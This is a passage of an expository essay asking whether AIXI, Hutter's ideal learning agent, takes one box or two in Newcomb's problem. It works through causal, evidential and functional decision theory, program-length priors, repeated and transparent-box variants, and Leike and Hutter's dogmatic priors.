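# AIXI and Newcomb's problem: is the agent paid for its choice or penalised for what it is?

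## Newcomb's problem, AIXI and the question

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about a player who must choose between two boxes after a very good predictor has acted on a forecast of that choice. William Newcomb devised it, the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and it has become the standard case on which theories of rational choice disagree. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. Hutter (2003) proposed it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Nobody can build it, because it would need unlimited computing power, but theorists use it to ask what an ideal reasoner would do.

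On the usual analysis, AIXI takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and finds the large one empty. People disagree about whether it ends up with little because of what it chooses or because the predictor penalises it for being the kind of agent it is.

### The two boxes

*Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, describes a game run by an alien called Omega. Omega gives the player two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Omega put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the player would one-box, and it has already left. It has predicted correctly in all 67 games so far, and it never plays with the same person twice.

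| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing starts from the fact that Omega has already left, so the player's choice can't change what is in the opaque box. If the box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, while taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000, while taking only the opaque box yields nothing. The player is $1,000 better off taking both in either case. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every possible state of the world.

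Dominance reasoning is unreliable, though, when the choice affects which outcome occurs. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who would rather be idle whether she is going to pass or fail. It would still be silly for her to conclude that she should not study, since studying makes her more likely to pass. The argument for two-boxing therefore also needs the claim that the choice does not affect the contents of the box. Two-boxers think that claim is obviously true.

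One-boxers start from the fact that the choice and the contents go together all the same. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb’s Problem* (2019), a lecture handout, first poses the choice with no predictor in the story, then adds one who is right 99% of the time and asks again. It defines the expected value of an option as the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by the probability of the relevant state given that the player chooses that option. Let *p* be Omega's accuracy, the same for players who one-box and players who two-box. Then:

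$$EV(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

$$EV(\text{both boxes}) = 1{,}000\,p + 1{,}001{,}000\,(1-p) = 1{,}001{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

If the predictor is 99% accurate, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. For a predictor with accuracy *p*, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever 2,000,000*p* is greater than 1,001,000, which means any accuracy above 50.05%, barely better than a coin toss.

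The figure is so low because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. If Omega is better at spotting one kind of player than the other, one-boxing has the higher expected value when the chance of a full box given one-boxing exceeds the chance given two-boxing by more than 1,000/1,000,000, or a tenth of a percentage point. Lewis (1979) observed that the dispute arises even when the player thinks the predictor's reliability quite poor, so the problem requires only a predictor with a slight edge, not a near-infallible alien.

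Neither argument makes an arithmetical error, and people tend to find one compelling and the other absurd. Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked thought the answer perfectly clear, but that they split nearly evenly over what it was (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*).

### Three rules for choosing

Philosophers have turned the two arguments into general theories. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that a player should judge an act by what it causes, holding fixed everything the act cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that CDT replaces ordinary conditional probabilities with causal ones, so that expected utility tracks an act's efficacy rather than how good a sign the act is. The player's probability *c* that the opaque box is full is therefore the same whichever act she considers. Two-boxing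 is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of *c*, so she takes both boxes.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a player should judge an act by what she should expect on learning that she had done it, using the conditional probabilities from the calculation above. Learning that she had one-boxed would be excellent news, so she one-boxes.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a newer theory, functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone computes or predicts it. Omega has an accurate model of that procedure, so a player who imagines it returning "one box" must also imagine that Omega predicted this and filled the box. She therefore one-boxes too.

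EDT and FDT agree about the boxes for different reasons, as an older puzzle called the smoking lesion shows. In the puzzle's imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, lung cancer. Someone who follows EDT doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. Someone who follows CDT or FDT smokes. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the crucial difference between the two problems is that Omega has a model of the player's decision, while the lesion has no model of anyone's. They compare the player and Omega's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out the same sum. No signal passes between the calculators, but they must give the same answer if both work properly.

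According to LessWrong's entry, the most common academic view as of 2016 was that CDT gives the right answer. AIXI is defined by a formula that doesn't name any of the three rules, so we need to know what the formula contains to see which rule AIXI resembles in Newcomb's problem.

### Weighing hypotheses by their length

AIXI begins with no knowledge of its surroundings, so it needs a way to weigh hypotheses before it has evidence. Hutter took one from Ray Solomonoff, who in work going back to 1964 treated every computer program as a hypothesis about where a stream of data comes from. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight.

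The rule has a concrete origin. Feed a computer fair coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the first ℓ flips happen to spell out one particular program of ℓ bits is one half multiplied by itself ℓ times. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string *x* is the chance that a machine fed in this way prints something that begins with *x*:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q)=x*}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *U* is the machine, the sum runs over the programs *q* whose output starts with *x*, and the star stands for any output after *x*.

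Suppose that on some machine only three programs for the string 010101 are short enough to matter. Their lengths are made up.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 4 bits | 1/16 | (already wrong) |
| Repeat 01 forever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 1 forever | 9 bits | 1/512 | 1 |

The first program is the shortest, but the second bit of the data refutes it. The other two fit all the data so far. Their weights are 16 to 1, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 16/17, about 94%. If it is 0, the third program is ruled out too. Solomonoff proved that predictions made this way converge on the true probabilities for any source whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

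A program's length in bits depends on the machine that runs it. The machine *U* is a universal Turing machine (UTM). A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a universal one can run any program written for any other, given a translator. On a different UTM, the instruction "repeat 01 forever" might take 12 bits instead of 5. Hutter regards this dependence as slight, because changing the machine alters lengths by no more than a constant. The constant hardly matters over a long run of data, but it can matter a good deal to a single decision made on little experience, because seven extra bits divide a program's weight by 128. The choice of UTM therefore determines AIXI's initial beliefs.

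### AIXI's formula

Unlike Solomonoff's scheme, which only predicts, AIXI also acts. It interacts with its environment in cycles numbered from 1 to some large number *m*. In cycle *k* it outputs an action *a*ₖ, and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation *o*ₖ and a numerical reward *r*ₖ. The actions and percepts up to a given moment make up the history.

A policy is a function from histories to actions, so it specifies what an agent would do after every possible history. Two agents can have the same policy but completely different code, just as two differently written chess programs might make the same move in every position. In Newcomb's problem, the relevant history includes Omega's explanation of the rules, and the next action is to take one box or both. The percept that follows shows how much money the agent gets, which is also its reward.

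The hypotheses come first. An environment program is a program *q* that takes AIXI's actions as input and returns percepts. Running *q* on the machine *U* with a full sequence of actions gives a full sequence of percepts:

$$U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$$

AIXI keeps every program that, given the actions AIXI has taken, returns exactly the percepts AIXI has received. One mismatch eliminates a program permanently. Each remaining program has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. The weight of a possible future under a plan of action is the total weight of the remaining programs that would produce that future under that plan.

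The choice is easiest to follow backwards. In the final cycle only one action remains. AIXI considers each available action, runs all the surviving programs on it, averages the rewards by weight, and takes the action with the highest average. One cycle earlier it does the same, except that for every percept that might come back it adds the best it could then expect from the final action. Working back to cycle *k* in this manner gives the whole definition, which Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote on a single line:

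$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last sum adds up the weights of the programs that fit a complete history, both past and imagined future. The bracket holds the reward still to come in that history. The other Σs average over percepts, which AIXI does not control, and each "max" picks the best of the actions it does control. "Arg max" means the action that makes everything to its right as large as possible. A true average would also be divided by the total weight of the surviving programs, but Hutter leaves this out because the total is the same for every action being compared.

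The alternation between maximising and averaging has to follow the order of events. Suppose that two programs of equal weight survive, one with a prize of 1 behind the left door and the other with the prize behind the right. AIXI's next action is to read a note that reveals which door has the prize. If AIXI picks the best door for each possible note and then averages, the plan of reading the note and choosing a door has an expected reward of 1. If it had to pick a single door before averaging, the expected reward would be one half. The interleaving therefore accounts for information that AIXI will have by the time it acts. It also makes AIXI plan for later rewards. In a game of chess where the only reward comes with the win, an agent that maximised just the next reward would play badly.

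No computer can evaluate the formula exactly. A machine can at best approach the right action in the limit, so Hutter describes AIXI as more a definition than an algorithm. Researchers have built simplified approximations, and one learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

### What a percept may depend on

Hutter requires environment programs to be chronological, which bears directly on the boxes in Newcomb's problem. A percept may depend on actions in the same or earlier cycles, but not on later ones. He pictures the agent and the environment as two machines joined by a pair of tapes. The agent writes its action, the environment reads it and writes a percept, the agent reads the percept, and the next cycle begins. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its percepts up to the end of one cycle therefore cannot depend on its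 action in the next.

Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read. In Newcomb's story, Omega might forecast a human's choice from a brain scan, but an Omega that is part of AIXI's environment cannot inspect AIXI's workings and must make its forecast some other way.

The chronological condition does not settle whether the contents of the opaque box depend on AIXI's choice. Omega's speech and the sight of the closed boxes come before the choice, so no admissible program can make them depend on it. But AIXI learns what the opaque box held only after it has acted, from the percept that completes the same cycle. The condition therefore allows both a program that computes the sum in the box from AIXI's action and a program in which the sum was there all along. It restricts what AIXI perceives and when, but not hidden facts that have not yet reached a percept. If the box were glass,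 AIXI would see the money, or its absence, one cycle earlier, and no admissible program could make that sight depend on the coming choice.

### Choice or type

Suppose Omega predicts that AIXI will take both boxes, and AIXI does so and leaves with $1,000. Does AIXI miss out on the $1 million because of its choice, or is it penalised for being AIXI? Commenters debated this question under Nate Soares's post "Newcomblike problems are the norm", dated 24 September 2014 on LessWrong.

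AIXI's low payoff can be seen as a result of its choice, because Omega applied the same rule to everyone. It filled the box for any player who was going to take only that box, and AIXI was not going to. But the low payoff also looks like a penalty for what AIXI is. AIXI is a formula, so its action follows mathematically once the UTM and the history are given, and Omega left the box empty before AIXI acted.

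Defenders of CDT have long made a similar complaint about human players, that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers". They consider the problem fair because Omega responds to the predicted decision, not to how the player reaches it. Whether the reply works depends on what Omega responds to, which varies between versions of the story. In Newcomb's original, according to LessWrong, Omega also left the opaque box empty for anyone who tried to decide by flipping a coin. Under that rule, a player who took one box because of a coin flip would get nothing, while a player who reasoned her way to the same choice would get a million.

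It is harder to make sense of the idea that AIXI could have chosen differently than it is for a human player. People ordinarily suppose that someone who took both boxes could have taken one, and that she would then have been a player for whom Omega had filled the box. But AIXI's choice is the value of a formula, so supposing that it could have chosen differently given the same inputs means supposing that the formula could have a different value for those inputs.

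## What AIXI chooses

The usual analysis, that AIXI takes both boxes, is right as long as AIXI gives no more than a thousandth of its weight to programs in which the contents of the opaque box depend on the action it is about to take. That threshold is simple arithmetic, but it is much harder to determine whether AIXI meets it, because that depends on the lengths of programs that nobody has written.

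### Three kinds of program

A newly started AIXI could not understand Omega's offer because, as Hutter points out, it would have to learn vision and language from scratch. An AIXI that understands the offer therefore already has a long history of interaction. The programs consistent with that history all reproduce Omega's speech and the sight of the closed boxes, but they can still differ in what they predict the opaque box will contain.

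In a fixed-contents program, what is in the opaque box doesn't depend on what AIXI now does. The box holds the million in a full-box program and nothing in an empty-box program. An action-reading program computes the contents from AIXI's action, so the box is full if AIXI one-boxes and empty if it two-boxes. Let *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ be the shares of the surviving weight that belong to full-box, empty-box and action-reading programs, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ = 1.

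| Program | Share of weight | Take only the opaque box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-box | *w*₁ | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty-box | *w*₂ | $0 | $1,000 |
| Action-reading | *w*₃ | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Assume that AIXI's reward is the money and that nothing later depends on this choice. AIXI then compares two weighted averages. Subtracting the average for two-boxing from the average for one-boxing gives

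$$1{,}000{,}000\,(w_1+w_3)-\big[1{,}001{,}000\,w_1+1{,}000\,w_2+1{,}000\,w_3\big]=1{,}000{,}000\,w_3-1{,}000$$

Hutter's formula implies that AIXI one-boxes if *w*₃ is above 1/1000 and two-boxes if it is below.

| *w*₁ (full) | *w*₂ (empty) | *w*₃ (action-reading) | Value of one box | Value of both | AIXI takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | $10,000 | $11,000 | both |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | $900,000 | $901,000 | both |
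| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | $20,000 | $11,000 | one |

AIXI takes both boxes whether it is 99% sure the opaque box is empty or 90% sure it is full. Giving 1% of the weight to action-reading programs is enough to make it take only the opaque box.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the threshold also corresponds to a difference in program length. Suppose the fixed-contents programs together weigh as much as a single program of some length, and the action-reading programs together weigh as much as one *d* bits longer. Then *w*₃ is 1/(1 + 2^*d*). With nine extra bits it is 1/513, and AIXI one-boxes. With ten it is 1/1,025, and AIXI takes both boxes by a margin of about $24. Ten bits is only about enough information to pick one item out of a thousand.

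The calculation leaves out perverse programs, in which the box is full only if AIXI takes both. If these have a share *w*₄, the advantage of one-boxing becomes 1,000,000(*w*₃ − *w*₄) − 1,000. For an AIXI that knew nothing about Omega, the programs "full for one-boxers" and "full for two-boxers" would be about equally long, so they would largely cancel out. Omega's speech and record break the tie. Hutter notes that a noisy environment is just a mixture of deterministic ones, so an Omega that makes mistakes needs no separate treatment. If an action-reading Omega is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, the threshold for *w*₃ rises only from 1/1000 to 1/980.

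Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that nobody can properly state Newcomb's problem for an agent outside its environment without first specifying the probability of each outcome given each action, and CDT and EDT disagree about these probabilities. AIXI's formula calculates them from the surviving programs. The probability of a full box is *w*₁ + *w*₃ if AIXI takes one box and *w*₁ if it takes both. The difference is *w*₃, so the threshold of a thousandth is the same threshold for this difference that an ordinary player would use when comparing expected values.

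AIXI calculates the shares entirely from the past, so considering an action does not change them, although a variant of AIXI that counts its own action as evidence calculates them differently. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) accordingly describes AIXI's standard mixture of programs as explicitly causal. AIXI reasons about the boxes like a follower of CDT who is unsure whether her choice affects their contents. When *w*₃ is negligible, AIXI takes both boxes for the same reason a follower of CDT would.

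AIXI also lacks the hypothesis that a single decision procedure produces both the choice and the forecast, which many one-boxers would regard as the true one. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, explains that an environment in AIXI's framework can respond to the action AIXI takes, but not to its policy or to how likely AIXI thinks it is to take that action. Hoang contrasts this with a predictor who knows how likely a player thinks she is to open each of *n* boxes, and who hides the prize in one to which she gives a probability of 1/*n* or less. She must then expect to miss the prize with a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n*. No environment program can do this to AIXI or represent Omega as responding to AIXI's formula itself. AIXI can only consider hypotheses in which the boxes' contents are already fixed or depend on its action.

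### The dispute over length

In the 2014 debate on LessWrong, the case for a small *w*₃ began with the premise that an experienced AIXI has seen objects stay where people put them. Its most heavily weighted programs would therefore resemble simulations of ordinary physics. In such a simulation, Omega arrives, thinks, puts money in a box or doesn't, and leaves. The program then stores the box's contents as it stores the position of any other object.

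Turning this into an action-reading program requires an exception that overrides Omega's normal behaviour when it deals with AIXI and sets the contents according to AIXI's action. The exception has to specify one box and one action among all those that AIXI ever takes, and it has to keep AIXI from seeing the result before it acts. It explains nothing that AIXI has perceived so far. If the program identified the action by its number in a history of a million cycles, that alone would add about 20 bits to its length. *w*₃ would then be about one in a million, and AIXI would take both boxes with an expected gain of $999.

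Other commenters thought this made action-reading programs sound stranger than they are. They argued that because Hutter's formula runs each program on a complete list of actions, the coming choice is on the program's input tape from the first moment of its simulated universe. The program can use that choice to set the universe's initial state, from which Omega's forecast and AIXI's action both follow in the normal order, without anything travelling back in time. A deterministic universe in which AIXI takes one box must have begun differently from one in which it takes two, and a good enough predictor could detect the difference.

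The chronological condition weakens this argument without defeating it. A program cannot use AIXI's choice while it is producing Omega's speech. But it can wait for the action, rerun its universe from a beginning that suits the action, and return the next percept, provided that everything AIXI has already perceived comes out the same. The prior penalises a program's length, not its running time, so the rerun does not make the program less probable. Programmers call this lazy evaluation, because the program works out the opaque box's contents only when it needs them.

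Defenders of lazy evaluation proposed some concrete designs, including a program that takes the laws of physics as axioms, adds AIXI's actions as further axioms, and searches for a proof of what AIXI perceives next. This program never stores the contents of the box, but its axioms still have to connect Omega's forecast with AIXI's later action. The laws of physics don't supply that connection because the program leaves out AIXI's own workings, so the connection has to be an extra axiom, which adds bits to the program.

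Another was a program that fixes Omega's forecast in advance and then runs forever without output if AIXI's action does not match it. A program that returns no percept contributes no reward, so a full-box program with this check adds $1 million to one-boxing and nothing to two-boxing, while an empty-box program with the check adds only $1,000 to two-boxing. If each has a share *u*, together they favour one-boxing by 999,000*u*, the same amount that an action-reading program with share *u* contributes before the fixed-contents programs are counted. The check is short, but the same program without it is shorter still and fits AIXI's history equally well. A program with the opposite check, which runs forever if the forecast comes true, is just as short as one with the first check and favours two-boxing. To favour the first check over the second, AIXI would need evidence that Omega's forecasts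 of AIXI come true.

The same commenters argued that AIXI would easily get enough evidence to outweigh the extra length. One guessed that an action-reading Omega would add less than a hundred bits to a program, while a camera can deliver hundreds of bits in a fraction of a second. Even a die roll, after enough bounces, gives AIXI about 2.58 bits it could not have predicted. But evidence raises *w*₃ only if action-reading programs predict it better than fixed-contents programs do. The two kinds of program can share one model of the camera, the die and everything else AIXI has seen, and differ only in how they model the box, in which case even a million bits of video would not change their relative weights.

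They also pointed out that AIXI has no built-in notion of its own body. It has to learn that its output moves a robot's arm, and it could learn in the same way that its output fills a box. That is also true, but AIXI has seen the arm move thousands of times, and before its first game it has never seen the box respond to its output.

The definition of Newcomb's problem does not settle *w*₃. It has been argued that if AIXI really believes it is facing the problem, it must give most of its weight to programs in which the contents vary with its choice. But the problem only requires Omega's forecast to match what AIXI actually does. An empty-box program meets this requirement when AIXI takes both boxes, even though the forecast would have been wrong if AIXI had taken one.

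Action-reading programs are thus legitimate hypotheses, and AIXI never gives them zero weight, so the form of the equation alone cannot rule out one-boxing. But Omega's accuracy alone need not raise *w*₃. Neither camp has given an actual program length. On a UTM that resembles an ordinary programming language, a special case for one box and one action probably adds well over ten bits, which is my only reason for thinking AIXI is more likely to two-box.

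### Watching a thousand other players

One commenter on the two-boxing side tried to make the example concrete. Before AIXI chooses, it watches Omega play with 1,000 other agents. Each time, it sees Omega fill the box or leave it empty before the player arrives, and it watches the box until the player has chosen. Omega predicts correctly every time, or perhaps 999 times. AIXI's own two boxes sit untouched throughout.

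Suppose that about half of the players take one box. Writing down their choices takes roughly 1,000 bits, and a program that treats the contents of the boxes as unrelated to the choices needs another 1,000 for the contents. A program that links the two saves almost all of the second thousand. Even one wrong forecast costs it only about ten bits, enough to note which game went wrong. AIXI will therefore become practically certain that Omega can forecast other players. (If all 1,000 players had taken both boxes, it would have learned only that the opaque box is always empty.)

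A program can extend the link to AIXI's own game in two ways. In one program, Omega works out each player's choice from facts about the player, so it has already done this for AIXI and the contents are fixed. In the other, a rule simply sets the contents equal to the choice, whoever makes it, and AIXI's choice is its action. Both programs reproduce everything AIXI saw in the first 1,000 games, so those games do not favour either one.

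The bare rule looks shorter, but timing is a problem for it. AIXI watched the money go in before the players chose. The program can arrange this for the other players because it generates their choices and can do so early. It does not generate AIXI's choice, and it cannot read AIXI's action until AIXI has acted. It therefore needs a separate rule that leaves the contents of AIXI's box undetermined for longer than those of any other box, even though AIXI has watched that box sit untouched the whole time. The example supports two-boxing because the more AIXI sees of Omega's method, the more an action-reading program has to treat AIXI as an exception. It still does not show that the exception takes more than ten bits to specify.

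If it does, AIXI two-boxes on either view of the fixed contents. If Omega can work this out without computing AIXI's uncomputable formula, it leaves the opaque box empty. AIXI may work that out too, and then take both boxes expecting to get $1,000.

### Playing again and again

Several commenters said AIXI would quickly learn to one-box if it played repeatedly. Repeated play is a different problem from LessWrong's version, in which Omega never plays with the same person twice, but it is a good test of how AIXI learns.

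Suppose AIXI has been two-boxing and has found the opaque box empty every time. The first empty box ruled out the program that always fills the box, and a program that fills it by fair coin flips loses half its weight with each empty box. Eventually only two hypotheses matter. Either the box is always empty, or the program reads AIXI's action and would fill the box if AIXI took it alone. Let *w*₃ be the action-reading hypothesis's share of the weight, and let *m* be the number of rounds left.

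If AIXI keeps two-boxing, it gets 1,000*m* dollars on either hypothesis. Suppose instead that it one-boxes once to see what happens. If the box reads its action, it finds the million, and it can go on one-boxing for a total of 1,000,000*m*. If the box is always empty, it loses $1,000 in this round and goes back to two-boxing. The trial is worth making when

$$999{,}000\,m\,w_3>1{,}000\,(1-w_3),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad w_3>\frac{1{,}000}{999{,}000\,m+1{,}000}$$

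| Rounds left | *w*₃ must exceed | Extra length AIXI can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1,000 | about 10 bits |
| 100 | 1/99,901 | about 16.6 bits |
| 10,000 | 1/9,990,001 | about 23.3 bits |

With one round left, this is the threshold from the single game. More rounds make AIXI more willing to experiment, but doubling the number of rounds makes up for only one extra bit of program length. If the program for an action-reading Omega is a hundred bits longer than the one for an always-empty box, AIXI needs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ rounds ahead of it before a single trial is worth $1,000. At one game per second, those rounds would take about three billion times the age of the universe.

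Both hypotheses predict with certainty that AIXI will find the box empty if it two-boxes, so two-boxing leaves *w*₃ unchanged. Meanwhile, the threshold rises as fewer rounds remain, so if a trial of one-boxing isn't worth making now, it won't be worth making later. Once these two hypotheses are the only ones left, AIXI therefore one-boxes at the first opportunity or never.

AIXI therefore learns to one-box quickly only if *w*₃ is large enough to begin with. Many simpler learning programs do learn it quickly. One that picks an action at random in 1% of rounds, for example, will soon one-box by chance, get the million, and keep one-boxing. AIXI never acts at random to learn, and experiments only when doing so has the higher expected reward.

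AIXI is known to explore too little. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it doesn't take, and that it can keep the bias of its prior indefinitely. Theorists had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad prior can prevent this, and that adding exploration alleviates the problem. One way to add exploration is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would eventually one-box, but if the action-reading hypothesis had a weight of one in 100,000, the agent would need about 100,000 draws, on average, before it first tried.

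Long repetition can lead AIXI away from one-boxing as well as towards it. An AIXI that began by one-boxing would have found the box full every time, which fits both a program that reads its action and a box that is always full. Taking both boxes as a test would gain it $1,000 in every remaining round if the box is always full, but would cost it $999,000 once if the program reads its action. The test pays when *w*₃ is below *m*/(*m* + 999). That threshold is about 9% with 100 rounds left and just over 50% with 1,000.

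Repetition also gives AIXI a causal reason to one-box that is absent from the original problem. Suppose Omega simply fills the box if AIXI one-boxed in the previous round. Taking one box then costs AIXI $1,000 in the current round and earns it $1 million in the next. Once AIXI had learned this, it would one-box until the last round and then take both boxes, as would an agent that follows CDT. One-boxing in a repeated game is therefore poor evidence of what AIXI would do in a single game.

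### A box that AIXI can see into

Now suppose both boxes are transparent. Omega puts the million in the larger-prize box if and only if it predicts that the player will take only that box after seeing that it is full. AIXI sees the contents in one cycle and chooses in the next.

The chronological condition settles this version of the problem, though it could not settle the original. AIXI has already seen what is in the box, so the condition rules out programs that read AIXI's action to determine the contents. The remaining programs all agree on the contents, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whether AIXI sees a million dollars or nothing. Lazy evaluation does not change this, because the program has already had to show AIXI the contents.

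This conclusion assumes that AIXI gets the money it sees. A program may instead make a visible million vanish when AIXI reaches for both boxes, or stop producing percepts at that point. If programs that stop have more than a 1/1001 share of the weight, AIXI does better by one-boxing when it sees a full box. It would then be responding to a hypothesis about what happens after its choice, not about how Omega filled the box. Everything AIXI has learned about money in boxes counts against that hypothesis.

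An accurate Omega will leave this box empty for AIXI, since AIXI would take both boxes if it saw the box full. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general difficulty that when a predictor reveals its prediction, the outcome depends on how the agent would respond to each thing it might learn. Suppose Omega fills the box for one-boxers and leaves it empty for two-boxers. A contrary player, who takes both boxes on seeing the million and only the empty box on seeing none, would falsify either prediction. AIXI takes both boxes whatever it sees, so a prediction of two-boxing comes true even when the empty box reveals it.

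### A different machine, a different choice

So far the argument has assumed a UTM on which ordinary physics takes few bits to describe and strange exceptions take many. AIXI's definition does not require such a machine. Leike and Hutter show how much freedom this leaves by constructing what they call a dogmatic prior.

They start with any computable policy, meaning one that a program could carry out, and any ordinary universal prior. Then they add an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent deviates, the environment gives it zero reward forever, which they call hell. The new prior gives a weight of one half to this environment and ε/2 to the ordinary prior, where ε is a small positive number they choose.

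As long as the agent follows the policy, both parts of the new prior predict the same percepts, so experience leaves their weights at 1/(1 + ε) for the environment with hell in it and ε/(1 + ε) for the ordinary prior. Leike and Hutter scale rewards so that the best possible value is 1. Deviating has value 0 in the environment with hell and at most 1 under the ordinary prior, so its overall value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If following the policy has a value greater than ε, AIXI follows it.

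The theorem requires that the policy be computable, that AIXI's history so far be consistent with it, and that continuing with the policy have a value above ε under the ordinary prior. If that value fell below ε, AIXI might deviate from the policy because it would have little to lose. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the result for computable deterministic policies, with a proof that gives each environment its own hellish counterpart.

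A computable policy can include the rule "take only the opaque box whenever Omega makes its offer" or the rule "take both". Suppose rewards are scaled so that $1,001,000 counts as 1, and ε is 0.0001, or about $100. If no rewards follow the game, the one-boxing dogma holds as long as the ordinary prior gives the box at least slightly more than one chance in 10,000 of being full. The two-boxing dogma holds even if the box is certainly empty, because the visible $1,000 is worth about ten times ε. An AIXI with the one-boxing dogma need not believe that the contents depend on its action. It leaves the $1,000 because it expects to lose everything if it takes both boxes, and since it never takes both, it never learns otherwise.

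If AIXI has a finite lifetime, as in the one-line formula, then for any policy, even an incomputable one, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows it to the end. Leike and Hutter title this result "With Finite Lifetime Every Policy is an AIXI". They also construct a machine on which AIXI has no preference between actions. The machine uses the first *m* bits of every program as a key that scrambles AIXI's *m* actions. With two possible actions, half of the keys swap "one box" and "both boxes" in any given cycle and half leave them unchanged, so both choices have the same expected reward and the tie-breaking rule decides. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural, since every program on it is longer than *m* bits.

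When Solomonoff's predictor predicts a computable sequence, changing the UTM changes its number of errors by at most a constant, because it keeps receiving data that correct its predictions. AIXI's data, however, depend on its actions, and Leike and Hutter conclude that no comparable guarantee can exist for it. One could try to rule out the dogmatic machines by requiring a natural UTM, but they see no prospect of an agreed definition of one. "AIXI two-boxes" is therefore a claim about AIXI on a UTM where a dogma about the boxes and an Omega that reads AIXI's action both require long descriptions.

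## When AIXI's own action is part of what it predicts

Hutter's formula feeds AIXI's action to each environment program as an input. No program has to predict the action, so the action is never evidence. If the action were part of the data, programs would have to predict actions as well as percepts, and considering one-boxing could change AIXI's estimate of what is in the box. An agent built this way can one-box even if it gives no weight to action-reading programs.

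### Choices and contents in pairs

In the 2014 debate on LessWrong, one commenter argued that AIXI already works like this. On that reading, AIXI's programs take no input and print a series of records, each containing an action, a percept and a reward. Programs that fit AIXI's history can differ in the next record they print. Four kinds of next record matter, one for each combination of a choice and the contents of the opaque box. Any other record, such as one in which an elephant appears, has negligible weight because an experienced AIXI has learned physics.

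To value one-boxing, the commenter kept only the programs that print "one box" next and averaged their rewards by weight. The same procedure gave the value of two-boxing. With *p* for the weight of each pair, the two values are

$$EV(\text{one box})=\frac{1{,}000{,}000\;p(\text{one, full})}{p(\text{one, full})+p(\text{one, empty})}$$

$$EV(\text{both boxes})=\frac{1{,}001{,}000\;p(\text{both, full})+1{,}000\;p(\text{both, empty})}{p(\text{both, full})+p(\text{both, empty})}$$

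Suppose that Omega is right 99% of the time and that programs printing "one box" have a tenth of the weight.

| Choice | Opaque box | Weight | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Full | 0.099 | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Empty | 0.001 | $0 |
| Both boxes | Full | 0.009 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | Empty | 0.891 | $1,000 |

One-boxing is worth 0.099/0.1 of a million dollars, or $990,000. Two-boxing is worth (9,009 + 891)/0.9, or $11,000. One-boxing programs started with only a tenth of the weight, but this doesn't affect the result because each average divides by the total weight for its own choice. The commenter concluded that AIXI one-boxes once it has enough evidence that it is facing Newcomb's problem.

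The calculation is sound, but it describes an agent other than AIXI. The misreading is easy to make because Solomonoff's programs run without input. When another commenter pointed out that Hutter's programs take the action as input, the first commenter accepted the correction but thought the argument still held.

The same four weights show that it doesn't. The pairs with a full box weigh 0.108 in total, and those with an empty box 0.892. Suppose these are the shares of full-box and empty-box programs in Hutter's sense. Each program must return a reward for both actions, so it counts in both averages with the same weight. One-boxing is then worth $108,000 and two-boxing $109,000. When the commenter's agent evaluates one-boxing, it discards the empty-box programs that print "both boxes", whereas AIXI keeps them and uses the reward they would return if it took one box.

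### Conditioning on an action and intervening on it

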